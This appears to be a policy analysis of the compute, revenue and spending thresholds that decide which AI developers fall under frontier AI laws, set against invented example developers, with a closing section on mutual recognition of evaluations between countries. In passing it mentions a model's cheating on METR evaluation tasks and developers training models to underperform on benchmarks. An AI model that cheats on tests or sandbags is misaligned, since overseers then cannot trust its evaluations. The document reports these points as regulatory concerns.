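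Developers know their own utilisation, so they can estimate compute more accurately. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 8 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.12 × 10²⁶, the result would be about 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under a threshold of 10²⁶.

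Such an error matters a great deal to a developer near the threshold but little to the regime as a whole. The compute used for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so an error of a factor of 1.4 equals less than three months' growth.

### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the best measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, reaches much the same conclusion. Their four main reasons are that regulators can measure compute, developers know it in advance, it is expensive, and more capable models tend to use more of it. Heim also worked on the study for the Commission, so these sources are less independent than they look.

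The first reason is the strongest. Two people with the same records should get similar compute totals, which isn't true of two people asked how dangerous a model is. Cloud companies also bill customers by chip-hours, so a regulator could check a developer's figure against the bill. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, as Erben and colleagues note, so the EU would often need another country's help. The check is also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

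Advance notice is useful because good testing takes preparation. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be reasonably certain of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final training run begins. The run typically takes two to six months. A regulator notified at the start has time to find evaluators, set up secure access and design tests, whereas a rule based on measured abilities can't apply until there is a model to measure.

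A compute threshold gives small developers some protection from the burden of testing, since a company that can afford an enormous training run can probably afford a test. The protection is limited, because a run can be large enough to count and still be within a start-up's reach. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million, which many start-ups could raise. OpenAI's Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, although its final training run used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $14 million at the estimated rate. The difference presumably reflects staff, experiments and older chips.

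Computing also gets cheaper. If its price falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, the rate Erben and colleagues cite, the $7 million run would cost about $3.8 million after two years and $1.6 million after five. A fixed threshold therefore reaches smaller companies over time.

The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers use more compute, data and parameters. The research institute Epoch AI found this pattern across 231 language models. But a safety regulator cares about what a model can do, which is less closely tied to compute. According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for predicting performance on any single task.

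*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, but performance rose sharply once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Even so, a regulator who can't predict when an ability will appear has a good reason to look closely at the largest models.

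### How many models cross each threshold

At the end of 2024, around 20 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and none was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). These are minimum counts, because developers rarely publish how much training compute they use and outsiders have to estimate it.

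Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become 16 to 25 times larger in two years. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and kept pace with this growth would use 3 to 5 × 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Only two models had passed the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* later counted more than 200.

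Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. At an illustrative $2 million a test, testing them all would cost between $50 million and about $4 billion. No regulator could plan its staffing around that range, although the upper end is probably best read as a sign of how uncertain the method was.

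Because of this, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and aiming to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their recommendation starts from the regulator's capacity, which is practical, but we can't infer how many models are dangerous from how many a regulator can test.

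### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until it falls tenfold is:

*t* = ln(10) / ln(*r*)

The table shows how long it would take for an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to need only 10²⁵.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
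|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |

The first rate means the compute halves every nine months. It comes from older research on language models and image classification that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites. The other two are illustrative. A precise rate for frontier models is hard to get because researchers would have to train very large models repeatedly with old and new methods, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, so progress may be slow for a year and then very fast.

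Whether this drift is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator that wants early warning of new abilities should watch the largest training runs, so a threshold that rises with them works well. But testing every model that could help with a cyberattack requires a threshold that falls as algorithms improve, so a regulator with both aims can't rely on a single threshold.

One proposal would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Suppose that run uses 10²⁶ FLOP today, so the threshold is 10²⁵. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold each year, in two years it would be 1.6 × 10²⁷ and the threshold would be 1.6 × 10²⁶. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, a model as capable as today's best would then need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵, or one-fourteenth of the new threshold. The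 rule would not require testing that model, even if today's best model needs testing because of what it can do.

That might be acceptable if society had adapted by then, for instance if software companies had fixed the weaknesses that the first model found. Heim and Koessler list such adaptation as one reason a threshold might move up, and better algorithms as one reason it might move down. Defences against a biological weapon would probably take longer to build than a software fix, so the threshold may need to move up for some risks and down for others.

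A threshold could also count "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ in this year's terms would become about 3.3 × 10²⁵ actual FLOP next year. Developers would lose the simple number that made compute attractive, because researchers have no agreed way to calculate the adjustment and the result depends on which ability they measure.

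### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the more capable one, but the formula includes only the smaller model's own parameters and tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that reusing models can preserve or improve abilities while reducing the training compute that counts toward a threshold.

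Erben and colleagues describe how much small models can improve when trained on synthetic data, which other models generate. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of school mathematics. With high-quality synthetic examples, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% using only about 2% more compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

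These gains were on one kind of task, and small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones. But someone planning an attack may only need a model that is good at one thing. Some specialised scientific models pose a risk with very little compute. When researchers used a drug-discovery tool to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A compute threshold for general-purpose models would miss such a tool.

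### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued against counting this later work toward a model's training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14% among the large models that they knew of. Developers also repeat it many times, so if it counted, they would have to keep recalculating their totals.

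They themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, so training compute alone can understate a model's capabilities.

Including the extra compute barely helps. If it equalled 20% of the pre-training total, the model would still be at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below a threshold of 10²⁶. Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, is an even clearer example. One round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. That is too little for any compute threshold to detect, though it also raised the model's average test score only modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

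Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute, which undermines the case for leaving it out. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training, and admit they wouldn't have expected this a year earlier. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

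Erben and colleagues would count self-play of this kind because it produces training material for that particular model. To reduce paperwork, they would let developers leave out minor steps that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked about them. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could then report as little as about 8.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the higher threshold. A 20% margin is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two common thresholds, but it would matter to any developer whose model is close to one of them.

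### Compute spent when the model runs

A trained model can often do better with more computing power, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and keeping the best. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to training compute.

A model with 400 billion parameters uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. An answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning therefore costs:

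2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is a tiny fraction of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used for training. But a billion such answers would use 8 × 10²⁵, more than twice the training total. The developer can't know before release how much compute answers will use in total, because that depends on how many people use the model and how much compute their requests take.

Erben and colleagues leave this compute out of their threshold because the company or person using the model often controls it. That is reasonable for deciding who must notify a regulator, but evaluators testing a model's full ability should still let the model reason at length, as a well-funded attacker would.

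### Which operations count

The formula leaves room for disagreement over which operations to count. In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the network processes each token. Some models also train on synthetic data, which takes compute to produce. The table uses invented models to show how much the counting rule can change the total.

| Model | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion work on each token, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ (active parameters) | 9 × 10²⁵ (all parameters) |
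| Ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, combined into a mixture of experts | 10²⁵ (largest model only) | 10²⁶ (sum of all ten) |
| A 5 × 10²⁵ training run on synthetic data that took 6 × 10²⁵ to produce | 5 × 10²⁵ (training only) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ (training and data) |

Erben and colleagues prefer the narrow count in all three cases. In the first, idle parameters perform no operations, so there is no compute to count. The narrow count is more doubtful in the second case. They argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have, but they accept that a developer could try to hide compute this way and that regulators might have to change the rule.

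The third case is also a legal problem. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because developers can use the same data for many models and often can't tell how much compute went into it. But a recital in the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory text, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Until officials settle the question, two developers with identical training runs could report different totals in good faith.

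Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used in those that don't feed into the finished model. Counting it would penalise a company for careful research, or for making mistakes that its rivals had already made.

### Cohere's objections

Cohere, a developer of language models, makes the fullest industry case against these thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Drawing on work by Sara Hooker, who then led its research lab, the company argues that compute is a poor guide to a model's ability and that ability is a poor guide to risk.

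On the first point, Cohere lists small models that outperform larger ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Cohere's own Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. This is good evidence against judging models by their number of parameters, but weaker evidence against judging them by training compute, which also depends on the amount of data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than training a 100-billion-parameter model on one trillion.

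Cohere compares judging a model's risk by its training compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without considering whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a loose live wire. A model that searches historical documents poses different risks from a similar model that summarises patients' notes, and a model trained on harmful data can do damage at any size. Cohere fears that compute thresholds will divert safety teams from problems such as bias and misinformation towards more speculative dangers.

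The comparison works for products with a known use, which sector rules can cover, but less well for a general-purpose model. Cohere also has an interest in one of its complaints, because it makes multilingual models. It points out that these need more compute for each added language, so a threshold may fall more heavily on them than on single-language models.

Defenders reply that compute should be only a first filter. Under Heim and Koessler's approach, crossing the threshold would lead to notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results would help determine which safeguards the developer needs. A harmless model above the threshold would undergo some unnecessary testing, but regulators could later lift any precautions.

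This answers half of Cohere's objection. Later tests can clear models that a filter flags by mistake, but they can't catch the models it misses, which is also true of the quick automated screen.

Erben and colleagues point out that in the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. This helps only if officials learn about the model, and without mandatory tests they have to rely on public benchmarks, incidents, researchers or whistleblowers.

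Cohere suggests instead covering the models that score highest on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. The threshold would then move with the state of the art and wouldn't depend on FLOP. But a developer wouldn't know whether its model was covered until after training, and might hold back the model's scores to avoid being covered. Cohere also proposes other measures as possible complements to compute, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how much to rely on the first filter.

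### When open-weight models catch up

If the compute filter misses a model, the omission is more serious when the model is open-weight. A company that sells access to a model running on its own computers can add safeguards after a late test or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and others can train the model further.

Whether a threshold covers an open-weight model that matches an earlier frontier model depends on how far it trails and how quickly algorithms improve. It also depends on how far above the threshold the frontier model was. If that model used *m* times the threshold, an equally capable one could fall below it after:

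*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*r*)

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives:

| Compute used by the frontier model | Threefold annual fall in compute needed | Sixfold annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10²⁷ | 25 months | 15 months |

An open-weight developer six months behind could match the first model without crossing the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but would have to cross it to match the other two. A developer 18 months behind could also match the second model without crossing it, and the third at the faster rate. Distillation could shorten all these times.

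An open-weight developer that catches up quickly still needs a very large training run, so the rule is more likely to cover its model. But governments and companies then have little time to act on what evaluators found in the first model. A longer lag gives them more time, but the open-weight model is then more likely to be released without testing.

Testing only the largest models can still be useful if regulators treat the results as a forecast of what cheaper models may soon be able to do. For example, if evaluators find that a frontier model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, software companies could start fixing the weaknesses involved before cheaper models, perhaps with open weights, can do the same. This only works if evaluators can tell the people who need to prepare, and confidentiality rules might prevent that.

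*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for open-weight models for at least some duties. This would cover more of them before release, when a test can still make a difference. But at the price Erben and colleagues cite, training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $700,000 in computing. If its developer also had to pay for a $2 million test, the test would cost nearly three times as much as the training run.

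## Adding company size and capability to the coverage rule

Few coverage rules now rely on training compute alone. American lawmakers have mostly added a test of the developer's size, so crossing the compute threshold isn't enough to trigger the heaviest duties. The EU has no size test, but its officials can extend coverage to a model below the threshold.

### The rules in 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Size of the developer | Main duties |
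|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | No test | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | No test | Publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also publish a safety framework and risk assessments |
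| New York's RAISE Act as amended, large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act bill, frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | No test | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act bill, large | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Also publish a framework, register, pass an annual audit |
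| FRONTIER Act bill, very large | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also retain an independent verification organization |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵ | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion | Test for listed risks, publish risk reports, engage an independent evaluator |

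The table leaves out Illinois SB 315, which may use different numbers from the California and New York laws even though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls it closely related to them.

In the EU, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut it, though Erben and colleagues point out that this is hard before the model exists. For a model below the threshold, the Commission can consider benchmark results and how widely people use the model.

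A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. California adds the compute for modifications to the original total, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it therefore seems to fall outside the law.

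The size tests also count different revenue. California counts all the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates, while Anthropic counts only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a very large model for its own use could therefore qualify as a large frontier developer under California's rule but fall outside Anthropic's framework.

The amounts in the FRONTIER Act bill cover three years, so its $1 billion spending test averages $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's figure. The totals are calculated on the first day of every month, so a new lab that spent $100 million a month would meet the spending test after ten months. If it also had the required revenue, it would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. California uses sales from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales rose sharply in January would stay in the lower tier until the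 following January.

Legislators can attach new duties to an existing definition. The RAISE Act, a disclosure law, defines which companies are large frontier developers. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require every company that meets that definition to hire an outside verifier each year. From 2029, the verifier would need state accreditation.

### Four invented developers

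The following developers are invented. Each has had the same figures for three years and offers its model in the EU, either free or for a fee.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 billion, of which $20 billion is from AI | $15 billion |
| Pre-revenue lab | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | $1.5 billion |
| Open-weight developer | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $80 million, all from AI | $400 million |
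| University | 10²⁴ FLOP | $3 billion from tuition, grants and hospitals | $50 million |

The rules treat them as follows:

| Rule | Incumbent | Pre-revenue lab | Open-weight developer | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if designated |
| California SB 53 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, large developers | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
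| FRONTIER Act bill | Very large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The incumbent is easy to classify. The university's revenue is six times California's limit, so it falls outside the state's rule only because its model is small. If it used donated computing power for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, California would apparently put it in the same tier as the incumbent. Anthropic's framework would still exclude the university, because it sells no AI and spends far less than $1 billion on research.

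The open-weight developer falls outside the American rules for different reasons. Over three years it has earned $240 million and spent $1.2 billion, enough for the FRONTIER Act bill's large tier, but its model has only half the compute the bill requires. The model has five times the compute Anthropic's framework requires, but the developer falls short of the framework's financial thresholds. A rule that combined Anthropic's compute threshold with the bill's financial thresholds would cover it.

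The pre-revenue lab is the most worrying omission. It has spent $4.5 billion in three years, yet the FRONTIER Act bill would not require it to have a safety framework or an auditor. It would have to tell the government about serious incidents and publish a report before releasing a model, but it would not have to publish that report if it used the model only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. A lab with nothing to sell is also the kind most likely to use its best model only internally. The bill requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, as California does, but only from large developers.

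### How "and" and "or" change the result

With *C* for the compute test, *R* for revenue and *S* for spending, the rules are:

- California's upper tier: *C* and *R*
- FRONTIER Act bill, large and very large tiers: *C* and *R* and *S*
- Anthropic's framework: *C* and (*R* or *S*)

If Anthropic's framework used "and" instead of "or", it would no longer cover the pre-revenue lab. If the bill required a company to meet either the revenue or the spending threshold, instead of both, the lab would move up to the large tier. But so would a start-up that had trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, earned $60 million over three years and spent $300 million. Congress may not want to audit that company every year.

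A better correction would be to drop the bill's revenue test and keep the spending test, which would cover the lab and leave out the start-up. In the large tier, the revenue test does little for small companies, because a large developer must also have spent $1 billion and the revenue test can exempt only companies that have spent at least that much. A $2 million AI test would equal 0.13% of the pre-revenue lab's yearly spending.

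Revenue is more useful in Anthropic's version, where it adds developers that sell a lot of AI but spend less than $1 billion a year on research, for instance because they build cheaply on others' work. Anthropic has an interest in this rule, because its "or" would also impose duties on well-funded newcomers that the FRONTIER Act bill would largely spare. The "or" is still the safer choice, because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has no customers.

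A rule that covered any company above either a compute threshold or a spending threshold would be too broad. A carmaker that spent $2 billion a year on self-driving software would be covered even if it had never trained a general-purpose model.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose dropping the compute test and regulating large developers as companies. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Of the four invented developers, it would cover the incumbent and the pre-revenue lab.

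They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering. It almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A compute threshold at that level would miss it, but a threshold based on company spending would cover OpenAI regardless of the size of its next model.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one might be very good at acting on its own but have no secret knowledge of biology, while a weaker model from the same company has learned from dangerous biological data.

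With a company-based rule, lawmakers also don't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they find. The companies would also report any decision likely to raise capabilities or risks substantially, whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

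This approach is modeled on financial regulation, where many duties depend on the size of the institution. A failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense. AI developers resemble banks because they keep running and changing their models after release. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which, like drugs, leave their maker's control after release.

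The paper by Brundage and colleagues that calls for audits of whole companies isn't independent support, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are both co-authors.

American lawmakers have adopted only part of the idea. California law and the FRONTIER Act bill use company size to decide who must write a safety framework, but that framework only has to cover the company's frontier models, meaning those above 10²⁶ FLOP. A covered company could therefore leave out a model like o1-mini. Anthropic's framework is broader on this point because a covered developer's risk report would address every model it offers to outside users.

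### Objections to the company-based rule

A developer could split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. California and the FRONTIER Act bill already prevent the simplest version of this by counting affiliates together. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. They are probably right about shell companies, but the companies that stayed just under the Sarbanes-Oxley limit seem to have done so mostly by legal means.

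Arguments over what counts as AI spending are more likely. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer that had spent $980 million over three years and then paid $30 million for extra safety tests would meet the spending threshold for an annual audit. Few companies would cut their testing for this reason, but the bill could avoid the problem by excluding those costs.

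Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously another objection, that the rule may cover too few developers. Models well behind the frontier might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and many of their developers might spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits on who may possess a model would work without close cooperation between countries.

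California's legislature conceded the same point in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

### Capability triggers

A rule based on what a model can do would cover the open-weight developer only if its model were dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition. The definition would be based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, and would be updated as those capabilities changed. The government would consult the private sector on it, so developers would have a say in whether the law covered them.

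EU law already includes a capability test. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training compute is above a set threshold. Because this definition is relative, a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 may no longer meet it in 2028, even though the model could still help. A coverage rule meant to prevent that harm would have to specify the ability itself.

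The main difficulty is that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A company could be halfway through a run before it learned that the law applied.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. That would hurt the public, which still gets much of what it knows about these models from the companies that build them.

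Even a cooperative developer might misjudge its model's capability, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Erben and colleagues note that an uncooperative one could train a model to do badly on a benchmark, or submit a different version from the one it releases.

These objections are strongest against a rule that relies on capability alone. If a compute or spending threshold already covers the largest developers, they have to run the tests regardless of what they expect to find. A capability threshold could then add smaller developers, and the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger for clearly dangerous abilities might be reasonable if legislators drafted it cautiously.

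An open-weight model would be the easiest to test this way, since a government laboratory could download it without asking anyone. But by then everyone else could download it too, so new duties would help only with the developer's next model.

### Who can move the thresholds

| Rule | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Up or down | When technology requires it |
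| California SB 53 | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice every year, starting by January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| Anthropic's framework | Not settled; a government agency would review the criteria | Up or down | Review at least every year |

The FRONTIER Act bill contradicts itself on thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold where it best separates developers who pose a catastrophic risk from those who don't, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms gave models below 10²⁶ FLOP a dangerous ability, the compute threshold would have to be lowered to meet the bill's criterion, and only Congress could lower it.

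Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later because it thinks the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. It doesn't say which capabilities would count or who would measure them.

A developer below the bill's threshold would avoid emergency orders as well as audits. The Secretary of Commerce could issue these orders only against frontier models, so an order couldn't stop the open-weight developer's 5 × 10²⁵ model, however dangerous it turned out to be.

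One reasonable argument for the restriction is that an official who could lower the threshold might bring dozens of small companies under the law without a vote in Congress. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erben and colleagues would also lower a compute threshold only as a last resort, after trying other regulatory tools, because a lower threshold could cover many older models. One such tool is the EU's power to designate individual models, but the bill has no equivalent.

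Raising the thresholds makes more sense for dollar amounts. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $744 million buys now, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Anthropic would adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation.

How quickly a regulator can update its compute threshold also matters. Erben and colleagues calculate that a regulator reviewing its threshold every six months should allow for training compute to double between reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, two years could pass between reviews, and a change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs would grow 32- to 56-fold over those two and a half years.

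Erben and colleagues would have a permanent expert body continuously reassess the threshold. The body could react to a sudden breakthrough, but the rule might change in the middle of a developer's project. Fixed review dates are easier to plan around, but they also let developers time their training runs to avoid a change. The regulator could reduce surprises by publishing the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall.

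California's procedure favours simple tests. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can check. Tests based on compute and revenue do well on all three criteria, while a test based on capability does badly on the first and probably on the others.

Congress could keep the power to lower the general threshold but let the Under Secretary designate individual models. The Under Secretary could publish the evidence for each decision, leaving out dangerous details, and the developer could appeal. This would cover the developer of a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without covering every other developer that used as much compute.

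## Shared standards and mutual recognition between countries

A developer that offers one model worldwide can fall under several of these coverage rules at once. If every government requires its own test, the developer pays for much the same work each time. Suppose a set of evaluations costs $1.5 million to run, and the documents for one regulator cost $500,000 to prepare. If five governments acted separately, the developer would pay $10 million. If all five accepted one set of results but wanted their own documents, the total would fall to $4 million. If they also accepted each other's rules, the developer would need only one set of documents, and the total would be $2 million.

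In its 2024 post, Anthropic asked countries to develop shared standards but only to experiment with mutual recognition agreements. That caution was sensible because governments have signed such agreements for many kinds of product, and parts of some were never used.

### Four degrees of coordination

| Degree | What countries agree on | What the developer still repeats | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
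| Common vocabulary and methods | What terms mean, and how to run and report a test | Tests and documents for each country's own rules | The 2023 mapping between Singapore's AI testing framework and the US standards agency's risk framework |
| A common standard | What a product or company must achieve | Tests in each country, against the same requirements | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI |
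| Acceptance of foreign test results | Tests done abroad count at home | Each regulator's own decision | The OECD's system for chemical safety data |
| Acceptance of foreign rules as equivalent | A product that is legal in one country is legal in the other | Almost nothing | Most goods traded between Australia and New Zealand since 1998 |

Countries can accept each other's test results without a common standard, as long as a laboratory in one country knows the other country's rules and tests against them. Accepting each other's rules is harder without a common standard. In 2004 the EU and the US agreed to treat their rules for some ships' equipment as equivalent, which they could do because both had based those rules on the same international maritime conventions.

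Each step also takes more control away from the importing government. A regulator that accepts foreign test results can still decide that the risk is too high, but one that accepts foreign rules also accepts another country's view of how much risk is tolerable. This may not matter much for a toaster, but few governments would let another country decide how much help with a biological weapon is acceptable.

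### How a mutual recognition agreement works

Most mutual recognition agreements cover test results or certificates. Suppose the EU and Japan agreed to accept each other's tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The agreement would work in five steps:

1. **Scope.** The two sides list the models, the risks and the legal requirements. They have to settle whose rules the evaluators apply, and what happens when a model is above one side's compute threshold and below the other's. In the usual arrangement, a Japanese evaluator would test a model bound for Europe against European requirements.
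2. **Designation.** Each government names the evaluators it vouches for. An accreditation body normally checks their staff, equipment and methods first. A country that already licenses evaluators could use its list of licence holders.
3. **Peer checks.** Before relying on each other, officials from each side watch the other's evaluators at work and read their files. They may also send the same sample to several laboratories and compare the results.
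4. **Use.** The developer takes the test once and sends the report to both regulators. The importing regulator accepts the result, decides for itself whether to allow the model, and keeps the power to act if the model proves dangerous.
5. **Suspension.** Either side can challenge an evaluator whose work looks poor. A joint committee investigates and can suspend that evaluator, or the two sides can suspend a whole part of the agreement.

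The peer check could suit AI well because governments can send an identical copy of a model to every evaluator. But they would need to agree on scoring beforehand. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, so a Japanese and a European evaluator could report very different estimates of a model's abilities from the same runs.

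The agreement would also need a rule for updates, because a developer may change its model a week after the test. Car parts don't raise this problem, since a certificate for one part covers every identical part.

### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which dates from 1981, is probably the most successful precedent. OECD members must accept safety data on a chemical from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines describe how to run each kind of test. The principles require the laboratory to keep raw data, put a named person in charge of each study and have staff outside the study check the work.

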